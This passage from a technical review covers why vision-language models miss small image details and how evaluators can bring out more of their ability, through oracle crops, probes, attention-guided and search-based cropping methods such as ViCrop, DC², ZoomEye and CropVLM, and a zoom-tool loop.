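Ge and colleagues used oracle crops in their main comparison, but the models' own boxes often missed the target. When they repeated the experiment with those boxes at a factor of 17, 33% to 78% of the failures persisted under every remedy, including a crop from the original file. Models working alone on a small image had more trouble finding the region than recognising what it contained.

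Zooming can also make correct answers wrong, which can cancel its benefit. At native resolution on TextVQA, the oracle crop corrected 19 of Qwen3-VL's failures that the sham did not, but it also made 39 correct answers wrong. The overall score stayed at 75%. The four explanations apply only to failures that a zoom corrects, and many errors remain even after zooming. On ZoomBench, the best score with an oracle crop was 56%.

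Ge and colleagues tested no frontier models, but Vohra and Xu tested seven newer models, most of them commercial. They first measured the smallest printed code each model could read on plain grey images of different sizes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read letters about 4 pixels high on an image 1,024 pixels wide, but needed 12 pixels on one 8,000 pixels wide, which the software shrinks. If shrinking alone were responsible, applying Anthropic's older, smaller size limit should have raised the 12-pixel minimum by a factor of 1.74, and the measured factor was 1.78. For isolated text, the loss therefore follows the resize closely, but shrinking removes pixels and tokens together, so this test can't determine which of them mattered.

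Vohra and Xu also asked 601 questions about small details in photographs. They compared sending the whole photo with sending an overview plus four or nine tiles cut from the original. The tiles raised the accuracy of the two Claude models by 11 and 15 points. Both models gained about 17 points on photos that Claude's software shrinks. On photos that Claude receives at full size, Claude Haiku 5.5 still gained 12.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 5.3.

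Missing pixels and too few tokens can't explain that second gain, because the photo had lost no pixels and Claude's software does not enlarge small images, so an object covers the same number of tokens in a tile as in the full photo. But in a tile the object shares the image with less background, and it appears twice, once in the overview and once in the tile. The comparison had no sham, so chance accounts for some of the gain. Even so, the comparison suggests that the interference Liu and colleagues found in small open models also affects current commercial ones, and that it affects the smaller of the two Claude models more.

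Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, separated tokens from content across 12 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. The models had to locate every copy of a given symbol or object. The researchers describe the size of a target by the number of tokens along its side:

S = m × s / t

Here m is the target's size in pixels in the original image, s is the scale at which the model receives the image, and t is the width of a token in pixels. A symbol 74 pixels wide on a drawing of 11,236 by 7,698 pixels shrinks to about 13 pixels when the whole drawing must fit into 2,500 tokens. With 32-pixel tokens, S is 0.4.

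Raising S helped Gemini 3.8 find small targets. Users can change the model's token allowance without changing the image they send, and at its three settings it found 44%, 54% and 71% of targets 8 pixels wide. This test may not completely isolate the effect of tokens. Google does not publish how many pixels each token covers, and Vohra and Xu found that Gemini behaves as if a larger allowance also preserved more of a large image's pixels.

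Adding more content to a request lowered performance even when S was constant. When Shi and colleagues sent GPT-5.6 eight tiles of a drawing in one request, it found 47% of the symbols, compared with 77% when they sent the tiles one at a time. They also compared the two effects using splits that show each part of an image at a smaller scale than before, which removes background but leaves fewer tokens for the target. When the symbols were originally large, these splits lowered the share of targets found in 19 of 21 combinations of model and data.

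How much each factor contributes differs between models. In tests with agents that zoom for themselves, enlargement accounted for most of GPT-5.6's improvement, and reducing the content alone brought no significant gain. For Claude, pixels from the original file contributed measurably.

Newer models also need fewer tokens. To find 90% of the targets with 90% precision, Gemini 3.8 needed an S of 0.76 and Gemini 4 only 0.29, with the same number of tokens per image. Sending the whole image met that requirement for 19 of 34 test drawings with Gemini 3.8 and for 32 with Gemini 4. The elicitation gap that Ge and colleagues measured on small models may therefore be much narrower for a current frontier model given the same pictures. The gap can widen again with larger pictures, because the number of tokens needed to show the whole image grows with its area and with the square of S. Showing the whole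 drawing above at an S of 1.5 takes at least 35,000 tokens, 14 times what the model receives when an evaluator sends the drawing as a single image.

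## Errors that remain when the detail is large enough

Many errors remain even after an oracle crop, and models have also failed on plain drawings in which nothing is small.

### Circles, lines and letters

The best-known drawings come from *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024). Its test, BlindTest, has seven tasks that a five-year-old could do. A model has to count the crossings of two lines, say whether two circles touch or overlap, and name the letter inside a red oval. It also has to count overlapping shapes, nested squares, the rows and columns of a grid, and the coloured paths between two stations on a simple subway map.

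Four leading models of 2024 averaged 58%, compared with 24% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 78%, and GPT-4o scored 50%. On average, the models were right about the two circles 87% of the time but counted overlapping pentagons correctly only 31% of the time. Some mistakes came from learned associations. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a group of more than five rings, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time, probably because the layout resembles the Olympic logo.

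The newest model in the study, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 73%, up from 58% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A version that reasons at length before answering scored 72%, so the extra reasoning did not help. All these models are now several generations old, and their scores are weak evidence of how current frontier models perform. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, made no errors in the letter-search test described earlier.

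Size explains few of these errors. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues drew the two circles at three image sizes, from 384 to 1,155 pixels wide. The narrowest gap between the smallest circles grew from about 3 pixels to 8 (or to between 5 and 6 after GPT-4o's automatic resize), yet accuracy stayed about the same. GPT-4o still made mistakes when the gap was as wide as a circle's radius. The one exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which counted overlapping shapes better in larger images.

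Spacing mattered much more. Both Claude models counted at least 96% of the circle groups correctly when the circles did not overlap, so they understood the question and could count. Familiarity also helped. When the researchers put a word in each cell of an empty grid, GPT-4o's accuracy in counting its rows and columns rose from 26% to 53%, although the grid lines had not changed.

Enlarging a whole drawing keeps its proportions, so these controls do not rule out that cropping to the gap between two circles would help. But in most of the other tasks, the evidence is spread across the picture. A crop of one ring removes the others that the model has to count, and a path has to be followed from one station to the next. More tokens can even make a model miss the answer. *SemVink* (2025) used pictures with concealed content that people notice when they zoom out. Models recognised this content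 when it covered 6 or 10 consecutive visual tokens but missed it when it covered 666.

### Two readings, and what a probe can show

When a model misses the gap between two circles, the encoder may never have represented the gap, or the language model may not have used the encoder's representation of it. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls the first a perceptual failure and the second an extraction failure.

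To tell them apart, researchers train a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works on a network's internal activations. They leave the network unchanged, run labelled images through it and record the activations at one layer, usually averaging them over all token positions to get a single list of numbers, h. They then look for weights w and a constant c that make

p = σ(w · h + c)

close to 1 when the circles overlap and close to 0 when they do not. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the probe also works on new images, the layer contains the answer in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

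Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes for the circle and line tasks on two small open models, Phi-3.5 and the smallest LLaVA-OneVision. The probes were right at least 99.4% of the time, both before and after the projector. The models answered 73% and 84% of the circle questions correctly, and 33% and 38% of the line questions, where guessing gives 33%. For these two tasks, the probe results contradict the researchers' initial suspicion that the encoder misses relevant details because it processes the image before the model processes the question.

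A probe can succeed even when the model cannot use the information. The circle probe learned from 8,880 labelled examples of a single yes-or-no question, whereas the language model gets one sentence and has to work out which of many features it needs. Its later layers may never have learned to use that feature. Probes can fail in the same way. One trained only on widely separated or strongly overlapping circles did badly on close ones, although a probe trained on close circles handled both. The same features were available to both probes, but the first had not learned to use them from the easy examples.

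A test of whether a model uses a piece of information has to change that information and check whether the answer changes. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on construction sites, therefore uses probes to test whether information is available and separate interventions to test whether the model uses it.

### From the encoder to the answer

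The gap between encoder and answer also appears in tasks that don't involve circles and lines. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with a direct readout of their vision encoders on six tasks, including judging depth and matching points between pictures. The models did far worse than their encoders, often scoring close to chance.

Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information is lost. Probes at every layer were about as accurate as the vision encoder alone, so the visual information was preserved throughout the model. Training a few extra input vectors to act as a better prompt helped only a little, so badly worded questions were not the main cause. The multiple-choice answers also resembled those that models give without an image.

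Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed in *VLMs Need Words* that the loss occurs because models compare things by naming them and struggle when there is no name. In their test, a model sees a marked point or shape in one image and picks its match from four candidates in another. Some targets have names, such as a bicycle pedal or a star, while others do not, such as the joint between two tubes of a bicycle frame or a random squiggle. To check what information the model held internally, the researchers compared its own tokens for the target with those for each candidate and chose the most similar. This method needs no training, but they report the result from the best layer, which slightly inflates it.

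The scores for Qwen3-VL-8B, where guessing gives 25%, were:

| Target | Direct answer | Answer after step-by-step reasoning | Comparison of internal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts with names | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Object parts without names | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Random squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |

The common shapes and the squiggles were drawn at controlled sizes, so size does not explain the difference in results. Reasoning in words made the squiggle results worse because the model invented descriptions and then relied on them. An evaluator who turns on step-by-step reasoning to get a model's best performance could lower its score on such a task.

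Two kinds of training improved matching accuracy. Shahgir and colleagues first taught Qwen3-VL-2B an arbitrary name for each squiggle, using exercises that did not involve matching. When the names were everyday words, its matching accuracy rose from 29% to 86%. They then trained a fresh copy directly on 1,000 matching pairs, and it reached 98.7% on squiggles it had never seen. It also matched up to 99% of mazes, which were not in its training data, and gained 16 points on faces. Accuracy fell to about 61% on the most intricate squiggles. The researchers conclude that many visual failures reflect a learned shortcut. Their results support this for matching tasks in small open models.

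### A signal that may not be the answer

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, used a logit lens on three open models as they answered yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. A logit lens applies the model's final output step to a middle layer to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. In 68% to 91% of the errors, depending on the model, at least one middle layer favoured the correct answer.

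Zhang's own breakdown suggests a simpler explanation for this apparently strong evidence of unused knowledge. The middle layers may lean towards "yes" whatever the picture shows. They favoured "yes" in at least 95% of cases where the model wrongly said "no", but favoured "no" in fewer than 5% of cases where it wrongly said "yes". Adding the middle-layer prediction to LLaVA-1.5's final one corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers and none of 51 wrong "yes" answers, which a constant push towards "yes" would also do. Zhang does not claim that such a correction raises overall accuracy.

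Zhang also tested whether the middle-layer signal affects the output, by replacing the internal state in a failed run with the state from a question the model had answered correctly. This changed none of 50 answers for LLaVA-1.5, none of 44 for Qwen2.5-VL and at most one of 50 for InternVL3. He concludes that the signal does not drive the answer.

The experiment leaves open whether these models had the right answer and failed to give it. To avoid simply copying an answer across, the replacement state was taken from questions with the opposite correct answer. If the correct answer to the failed question was "yes", the new state came from a run that ended in "no", so there was little reason to expect the output to change to "yes" even if the layer did control it.

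### Recovering evidence without new pixels

If a model has evidence it does not use, directing its attention to that evidence should correct some errors. Wu, Yu and Latecki (2026), in *InCue*, first tested this by giving LLaVA-1.5-7B a second copy of the tokens for the relevant region. Accuracy rose by 12.1%, compared with 2.3% when they copied the same number of tokens from the whole image. Ge and colleagues had found that a similar repetition corrected only a minority of failures.

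Wu and colleagues' main method, InCue, adds no tokens and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For each visual token it measures two things: how much attention the question's text pays to the token, and how strongly a small change in the token would affect the model's uncertainty about the answer. It multiplies the two,

Jᵢ ∝ Aᵢ × Sᵢ

where A is the attention and S the sensitivity, and finds the part of the image where the product is highest. It then nudges the visual tokens over about six steps so that more of the model's attention falls there.

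InCue raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on V\* from 79.1% to 82.7% at native resolution (seven more correct answers) and from 68.6% to 73.8% with a budget of 2,048 tokens (ten more). These scores are somewhat favourable because Wu and colleagues report each method at its best setting and step. Ge and colleagues' oracle crop raised the same model's native-resolution score about four times as much. Redirecting attention therefore provides part of the benefit of a well-placed crop, but most of that benefit still depends on encoding the region again.

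Other methods work on the same principle. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) found that the deeper layers of several models often attend to the right region even when the answer is wrong. Using that attention to mask the rest of the image raised accuracy in four model families without training. *Visual Scaffolding* (2026) re-inserts visual evidence while the model is reasoning. When the model needs to consult the image again, it produces a special marker. A small added network then selects the relevant features from the already encoded image and inserts them into the text the model is writing, where the model can use them in later steps. This method requires components that ordinary models lack.

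### Evidence that perception is limited

The broadest evidence for the first reading comes from *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025), which uses 2,612 generated questions based on psychologists' tests of human vision. The tasks include counting shapes, reading letters against a noisy background and completing a partly erased figure. Seven people averaged 96.49%, and the best model averaged 50.05%. On one shape-matching task, the gap between people and commercial models grew from 12 points on easy items to 45 on hard ones.

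The gap is large partly because Kanade and Ganu set the range of difficulty by finding where GPT-4o began to fail often, so the test contains many items chosen to be hard for such models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Small shapes also contributed to some of the failures, since accuracy on shape matching dropped when the shapes shrank to about the width of one encoder patch.

The training result is harder to dismiss. Kanade and Ganu trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 67,000 new examples of the same kinds of question, and its average score rose only from 41% to 52%. Shahgir and colleagues brought a smaller model close to perfect on one task with just 1,000 pairs. Success with one visual skill therefore does not guarantee success with another. The contrast does not show which abilities were missing before training, because the two experiments used different tasks, models and training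 methods.

A good score can also overstate what a model perceives. In a separate set of visual reasoning puzzles, Kanade and Ganu found that 29% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct answers rested on reasoning that misdescribed the picture.

More recent work suggests that models are weak at tracing lines and judging depth. According to *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), Qwen3-VL recognises the basic visual attributes of a diagram but struggles to tell which way an arrow points or to follow a path of several steps. In *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026), no model, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5, was significantly better than chance at judging which things were nearer, and most leaned towards answering "near". Chance-level answers do not establish that a model lacks depth information, however, because Fu and colleagues found that encoders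 can hold depth information that the models' answers do not reflect.

The image can also mislead a model. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) asked about attributes that objects did not have and compared each wrong "yes" with the answer the model leaned toward without a real image. The effect of the image predicted the errors better than that leaning did. A language model that ignored its visual input would not produce this pattern, but the result does not show whether the fault lies in the encoder or later in the model.

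### Which failures count as under-elicitation

Whether an error counts as under-elicitation depends mainly on whose use of the model the test is meant to predict, and less on where in the network the answer was lost. If a different prompt, image size or crop corrects the error, and the evaluator can choose it without knowing the answer, the error counts as under-elicitation unless the test is meant to measure what the model can do with a single look at the image. Spacing the shapes further apart, as BlindTest does, is not this kind of correction, because a user can't separate overlapping rings in a photograph before asking how many there are.

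A successful probe is not enough to show under-elicitation, because the answer comes from the probe rather than the model, and the probe has been trained on thousands of labelled examples. Its success is still a good reason to try further training before concluding that the model cannot do the task.

Methods such as InCue need access to the model's internal calculations. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone has it to an open model, but customers of a commercial service do not. An error that InCue corrects should therefore count as under-elicitation when the test concerns an open model or one that somebody might steal, but not when the test estimates what a service's customers can do.

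Fine-tuning results are the hardest to interpret, because training can bring out an existing ability or create a new one. Shahgir and colleagues' training on 1,000 matching pairs comes close to METR's standard of a little training that helps on nearly any task, since the improvement carried over to mazes and faces. Teaching the model names for shapes does not meet that standard, because it would need more training for every new shape. Kanade and Ganu trained on 67,000 examples, which is more than a little training, and most of the gap remained. It is therefore reasonable to treat the remaining errors as real limits of that model until someone finds a better method.

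Whether fine-tuning brings out an ability or creates it matters much less for a rule-out claim. A misuser who can fine-tune the model cheaply gets the capability either way, so the evaluator should count it whenever the scenario includes such a person. If the model is available only through a service that doesn't allow fine-tuning, the fine-tuned result describes what could happen after the model is stolen or openly released, and the evaluator should report it separately from the score customers can reach today.

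## Choosing crops automatically

Researchers have written several programs that find the relevant detail in an image, so an evaluator can get the benefit of an oracle crop without knowing where the answer lies. Each program takes an image and a question, scores regions by how likely they are to contain the answer, crops the best one, and asks the model the question again with the crop. Some stop after one crop, and others continue until the model indicates that it can answer. In all of them the program selects the region, rather than the model as with a zoom tool.

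### Locating the answer from the model's attention

*ViCrop*, the method in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, builds on two findings about why small details cause errors. The first is the dependence on size mentioned earlier. The researchers marked the answer's location by hand for 4,370 TextVQA questions and grouped the questions by the share of the image that the answer covered. They then measured accuracy with and without an oracle crop:

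| Model and input | Under 0.5% of the image | 0.5% to 5% | 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, whole image | 39.4% | 47.7% | 50.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, with oracle crop | 70.0% | 65.4% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o, whole image | 65.8% | 72.8% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o, with oracle crop | 75.6% | 81.3% | 71.7% |

When given the crop, LLaVA-1.5 did best on questions about the smallest text, so those questions were not inherently harder. Text size mattered less for GPT-4o, which read medium text better than large text.

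For the second finding, the researchers measured attention, the weight a language model gives each visual token as it produces a word. They divided the attention inside the marked region by the average for all boxes of the same size. In four open models, this ratio was above 1 in most layers, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. They concluded that the models can locate small details but fail to perceive them. But a ratio above 1 only means that the region gets more than its share of attention on average, so another region may still get the most in a given photograph.

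ViCrop has three ways of scoring the patches of an image. *Relative attention* runs the model twice, because some patches attract attention whatever the question is. The first run uses the real question q and the second uses q′, "Write a general description of the image." The score of each patch is

relative attention = A(image, q) / A(image, q′)

where A is the attention that the first word of the answer pays to the patch. The researchers chose which layer to read from a small sample of TextVQA questions.

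*Gradient-weighted attention* needs only the real question. It multiplies each attention weight by a gradient, which measures how much the model's confidence in its most likely first word would rise if that weight increased. It sets negative gradients to zero. The *pure gradient* method doesn't use attention and instead measures how strongly that confidence depends on each pixel. Plain areas such as blue sky sometimes get high values, so the software filters out areas without edges.

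Each method produces a heat map, which the software turns into a box. It slides square windows of several sizes, from one to two times the model's input size, over the map and finds the position with the highest total for each size. It then picks the window whose total most exceeds those at neighbouring positions, because the total for a window that is much too small or too large hardly changes when the window moves. The software resizes the chosen region to the model's input size and adds its tokens to those of the full image.

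Relative attention therefore takes three runs of the model, two to place the box and one to answer. The gradient methods take two runs plus a backward pass through the network. The researchers first cut the large photographs in V\* into blocks smaller than 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, scored each block separately and joined the heat maps. An average V\* photograph makes six blocks, so relative attention takes 13 runs.

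The results for two open models were as follows. A-OKVQA and VQAv2 mostly ask about large objects.

| Model and method | V\* | TextVQA | A-OKVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, no crop | 42.4% | 47.8% | 59.0% | 75.6% |
| Relative attention | 62.3% | 55.2% | 60.7% | 76.5% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 57.1% | 56.1% | 59.9% | 76.1% |
| Pure gradient | 46.1% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 75.9% |
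| InstructBLIP, no crop | 35.6% | 33.5% | 60.1% | 76.3% |
| Relative attention | 42.4% | 45.4% | 61.3% | 76.8% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 37.7% | 45.7% | 61.8% | 76.1% |
| Pure gradient | 37.2% | 42.2% | 61.6% | 76.7% |

Scores on the large-object benchmarks moved by less than 2 points, so the extra crop did little harm where it wasn't needed.

The V\* results also qualify the claim that a model's attention finds the right region. When LLaVA-1.5 had to find the region in the whole photograph, relative attention reached only 47.6%, compared with 62.3% using blocks. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to 336 by 336 pixels, so small objects nearly disappear and attention can't reliably locate them. Even on the smaller TextVQA images, the best ViCrop method gained about 8 points for LLaVA-1.5, roughly half of the 17 or so that oracle crops gained on the questions with marked answers.

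An earlier version of this work, *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023), also tried outside vision models. One was CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text. In each of 20 rounds, the software makes four crops, each removing a tenth of the current picture from a different side, and keeps the one that best matches the question. The final crop covers about 12% of the image (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), which is still much larger than a label that covers less than 0.5%. The ViCrop paper later tested CLIP and two other outside models with LLaVA-1.5, and none raised its TextVQA score by more than 1.6 points.

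### Searching an image piece by piece

Search methods look at parts of the image at higher magnification instead of relying on one view of the whole. Their cost depends on how many parts they examine. Suppose the software splits an image into four, splits each quarter into four, and does so once more. Examining everything takes

4 + 16 + 64 = 84 crops

whereas following only the best-scoring piece at each level takes 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. Either way, the smallest pieces are an eighth of the image's width and height. But software that follows only the best branch can't undo a wrong choice. If it picks the right piece 90% of the time at each level, it reaches the target in only 73% of images (0.9³). The first choice is also likely to be the hardest, because the target is then at its smallest.

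Evaluator-side tiling skips the search. The evaluator cuts the image into a fixed grid, asks the same question about every tile and merges the answers. In the example this takes 64 calls, one for each of the smallest pieces. Vohra and Xu got their gains with Claude from a variant that sent an overview and all the tiles in one request.

Penghao Wu and Saining Xie introduced guided search in 2023, along with the V\* test. Their system, SEAL, uses a specially trained model and an extra high-resolution encoder to look for the objects a question mentions. It scored about 75% on V\*, but the training did not carry over well to other material. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* reports 36.3% for SEAL on TextVQA, well below LLaVA-1.5 with ViCrop.

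Wang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Divide, Conquer and Combine*, proposed a method, DC², that needs no training. It works in three stages:

1. The software splits the image into quarters repeatedly, down to the encoder's input size, and averages together pieces that look alike to save time.
2. The model describes each of the smallest pieces in words and lists the objects in it. It then describes each larger piece with the help of the descriptions of its parts.
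3. The software keeps only objects that the model reported at two successive levels, and stores their locations.

For each question, the software looks up the objects mentioned, has the model describe the pieces that contain them, and adds those descriptions to the question. DC² builds its list of objects before receiving any questions, so an evaluator with many questions about one image has to do most of the work only once. But the model may fail to list an object needed to answer a question.

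DC² raised LLaVA-1.5-7B from 46.2% to 57.3% on V\*. On HR-Bench 8K, which Wang, Ding and colleagues built from 200 photographs about 8,000 pixels wide, four models gained only 1 to 3 points. DC² with LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 36.5% on that test when it ran at the same speed as guided search, which scored 35.6%.

ZoomEye, from Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ZoomEye*, shows the model the actual crops and can back out of a wrong turn. The model first names the objects that the question depends on. For each piece of the image, the software then asks whether the object is visible there and whether further zooming might reveal it. It turns the probabilities of the two possible replies into a confidence between −1 and 1:

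confidence = 2 × P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) − 1

A weighted average of the two confidences gives the piece its priority:

priority = α × confidence(zooming may reveal it) + (1 − α) × confidence(visible now)

Shen and colleagues explain that α should be large at first, when a small object is unlikely to be visible, and shrink as the search goes deeper. The formula they give for α does the opposite, so anyone rebuilding the method would need to check this weighting. The search then runs as follows:

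1. Take the piece with the highest priority among all those waiting, starting with the whole image.
2. Ask the model whether it could answer the question from this view.
3. If its confidence passes a threshold, stop and use this piece as the crop.
4. Otherwise split the piece into four, score the parts, add them to the waiting pieces and return to step 1.

Pieces that scored lower in an earlier comparison stay in the queue, so the next step may jump to a different part of the picture. If the search takes a long time, the software gradually lowers the threshold. For counting questions, it searches to a set depth without stopping early and collects every piece in which the model is confident it sees one of the objects.

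ZoomEye raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score on V\* from 75.4% to 90.6%, and InternVL2.5-8B's from 69.1% to 84.8%. LLaVA-OneVision needed 8.2 steps on average. Each step takes one query about the current piece of the image and, unless the search stops there, two about each of its four parts. An average search therefore takes up to about 66 yes-or-no queries, plus the calls to name the objects and give the final answer.

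Splitting each piece into 16 instead of four cut the average to 5.0 steps, but by the same arithmetic the search could take about 134 queries, because each split creates 16 parts to score. The actual query counts are lower when the search reaches pieces too small to split. Each query needs only one word of output, but the model still has to process the images every time.

### Training a small model to place the crop

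In *CropVLM*, Carvalho, Dias and Martins (2025) trained a separate model to predict the box instead of searching for it at test time. CropVLM has 256 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of the models it assists. It takes the image and the question as input and outputs the four coordinates of one box. The answering model then receives the full image and the crop, so each question takes one call to each model.

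Carvalho and colleagues first trained the cropper on rough boxes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The smallest of these often missed the target, so they enlarged them, some by a factor of 45. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts. The cropper proposed six boxes for each training question, and a second small model received the full image with each crop in turn. The reward r for a box was the logarithm of the probability that this second model gave to the correct answer. Training compared each reward with the others for the same question:

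advantage of box i = (rᵢ − mean of the six rewards) / standard deviation of the six rewards

Training made the cropper more likely to choose boxes with a positive advantage. The cropper needs correct answers during training but not during a test, so its boxes are not oracle crops.

In tests by Carvalho and colleagues, CropVLM raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 42.4% to 50.8% on V\* and from 48.0% to 53.9% on TextVQA. It also raised the V\* score of GPT-4.1 nano, a commercial model whose weights are not public, from 33.0% to 42.4%. Without the crops, GPT-4.1 nano declined to answer 31 of the 191 questions, often stating that the object was not in the picture. The crops reduced that number to two. Many of its original failures therefore looked like refusals, although the model had just not found the object.

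These gains come from tests with severe limits on image size. Carvalho and colleagues capped Qwen2.5-VL-3B's input at 448 by 448 pixels, and it scored 51.3% on V\* without cropping and 60.7% with the best cropper. Shen and colleagues allowed the same model almost 13 million pixels, and it scored 77.0% without cropping. An evaluator who can raise the visual-token budget should therefore do so before adding a cropper, although Carvalho and colleagues report that crops also help at much higher resolutions.

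CropVLM's advantage over ViCrop on V\* is also uncertain. Carvalho and colleagues measured 49.2% for LLaVA-1.5 with ViCrop's relative attention method, while ViCrop's own paper reports 62.3%. Their figure is close to the 47.6% that ViCrop reached without cutting photographs into blocks, so they probably left that step out. CropVLM did better than ViCrop with both open models on questions about scanned documents, which were part of CropVLM's training.

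### How automatic crops go wrong

The most direct failure is cropping the wrong region. LLaVA-OneVision answered 93.5% of V\* questions correctly when ZoomEye's crop covered at least half of the target, compared with 54.6% when the crop covered less. Part of this difference is probably because objects that are hard to find are also harder to recognise.

A fixed grid can also cut through an object. The model may mistake one half for something else, or report an object that isn't there. For this reason, DC² discards objects that the model reports at only one level, and removing that filter lowered LLaVA-1.5's average score on V\* and HR-Bench 8K by 4.6 points. False reports also become more likely as the number of tiles grows. If the model wrongly reports a target in 2% of empty tiles, a grid with 63 empty tiles will produce at least one false report in 72% of images (1 − 0.98⁶³). An evaluator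 who accepts any positive tile would therefore wrongly count the target as present in most images that don't contain it.

Automatic cropping helps least with questions about relations between distant objects. ViCrop can enlarge only one region, and its developers found that it performed poorly on relations and counting. ZoomEye draws one box around everything it has found, so if two objects are at opposite edges, the crop is nearly the whole image. On HR-Bench 8K, it raised LLaVA-OneVision's score from 67.3% to 88.5% on questions about one object, but lowered it from 52.3% to 50.0% on questions about several. It also lowered the model's score from 61.4% to 48.5% on questions about positions in aerial and satellite images. In the example Shen and colleagues examined, the search found the right object, but the model could not relate the crop's position to the full image.

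In *ActiView*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this loss of context directly. They wrote 325 questions that mostly require evidence from more than one part of an image, and restricted what the models could see. In one version, a model saw the full picture at low resolution and chose which parts to enlarge. In another, it started with one part and could ask for others. Averaged over the versions, GPT-4o scored 66.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 68.0%, while people scored 84.7%. SEAL, which Wu and Xie had trained for visual search, averaged 44.1%, the lowest of the 17 models with detailed results.

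Choosing the wrong parts explained much of the shortfall for some models. InternVL2-8B selected only 41% of the parts that mattered, and its score rose from 56.0% to 73.2% when it received the evidence marked by human annotators. GPT-4o selected 69% and gained only about 5 points from the same help. Even with that evidence, none of the 17 models passed 75%. The models also tended to do better with one complete image than with all of its parts shown separately, so replacing the image with tiles may lower the score even if it makes every detail legible.

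Cropping can also cause counting errors. Suppose a photograph shows a row of 40 evenly spaced bottles, and the evaluator cuts it into two tiles that overlap by a tenth of the photograph's width. About four bottles appear in both tiles, so adding the two counts gives about 44. Without the overlap, a bottle on the border is split in two, and the model may count both halves or neither.

A better procedure is to ask for a box around each bottle, convert the boxes to positions in the full photograph and remove duplicates. The usual method, which DC² also uses for overlapping pieces, is called non-maximum suppression. The software keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. A common measure of overlap is

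overlap = area shared by both boxes / total area covered by the two boxes

This removes duplicate counts of bottles that appear in overlapping tiles, but not the duplicates created when a tile boundary cuts a bottle in half, because the boxes around the two halves do not overlap. It may also remove a real bottle that stands partly behind another.

### What access each method needs

Researchers have tested four of these methods on V\* with LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model's starting score varies between papers, probably because prompts and grading differ.

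| Method | V\* score without and with the method | Calls to the answering model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViCrop, relative attention | 42.4% → 62.3% | 13 for an average V\* photograph, 3 for a small image | Weights |
| DC² | 46.2% → 57.3% | At least one per piece, largely reusable for later questions | Text replies |
| ZoomEye | 48.7% → 83.3% | Up to about 70, judging by LLaVA-OneVision | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" |
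| CropVLM | 42.4% → 50.8% | 1, plus 1 to the cropper | Text replies |

LLaVA-1.5 downsamples the average V\* photograph by a factor of about 31, which leaves more room for improvement than usual. The gains were smaller for models that accept larger images. ZoomEye added about 35 points for LLaVA-1.5 but 12 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. None of these papers tests a current frontier model.

ViCrop reads attention weights and gradients, so it needs the same internal access as InCue. ZoomEye works through an interface that returns word probabilities. If a service returns only text, an evaluator could ask the model to rate its confidence or could run each query several times, but Shen and colleagues tested neither substitute. DC² needs only text from the model if the evaluator skips merging similar pieces, and skipping that step changed its accuracy very little. Tiling and outside croppers such as CLIP work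 with any service that accepts images.

An evaluator without access to a model's weights can also have an open model choose the box, then send the crop to the closed model. Carvalho and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 nano, using a cropper that had never received feedback from it. The resulting score measures the two models together, so it shows what a user who runs both could achieve but overstates what the closed model can find alone.

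## Letting the model zoom and edit the image itself

With a zoom tool, the model chooses the crop, so the score reflects what it can find by itself. The evaluator only needs a service that accepts images and lets the model call functions, not access to weights or probabilities.

### How the loop works

Yasser and Abrams (2025), in *Giving Claude a Zoom Tool for Reading Fine Image Detail*, published working code for Anthropic's Claude models. A tool in this sense is an ordinary function in the evaluator's program. The model writes the function's name and the values it wants to pass, and the program runs the function and sends back the result. The loop has five steps:

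1. The program shrinks the image to the size that Anthropic's software would have chosen anyway, and sends it to Claude along with its width and height.
2. Claude either answers the question or requests a region by giving the pixel coordinates of its edges.
3. The program converts those coordinates into positions in the original file, multiplying them by the original width divided by the width of the version Claude received.
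4. It crops the region from the original and enlarges the crop to the largest size within Claude's image limits.
5. It returns the crop with a sentence stating its position and size, and Claude decides again whether to answer or zoom.

Resizing in the first step prevents the coordinate mismatch that makes models click in the wrong place. For the earlier 4K screenshot, a Claude model with the higher limits receives 2576×1449 pixels, so the multiplier is 3840 / 2576 ≈ 1.49. If Claude requests a 268×151 pixel region around the small label, the program cuts about 400×225 pixels from the original, which gives the same enlarged crop that the evaluator made by hand.

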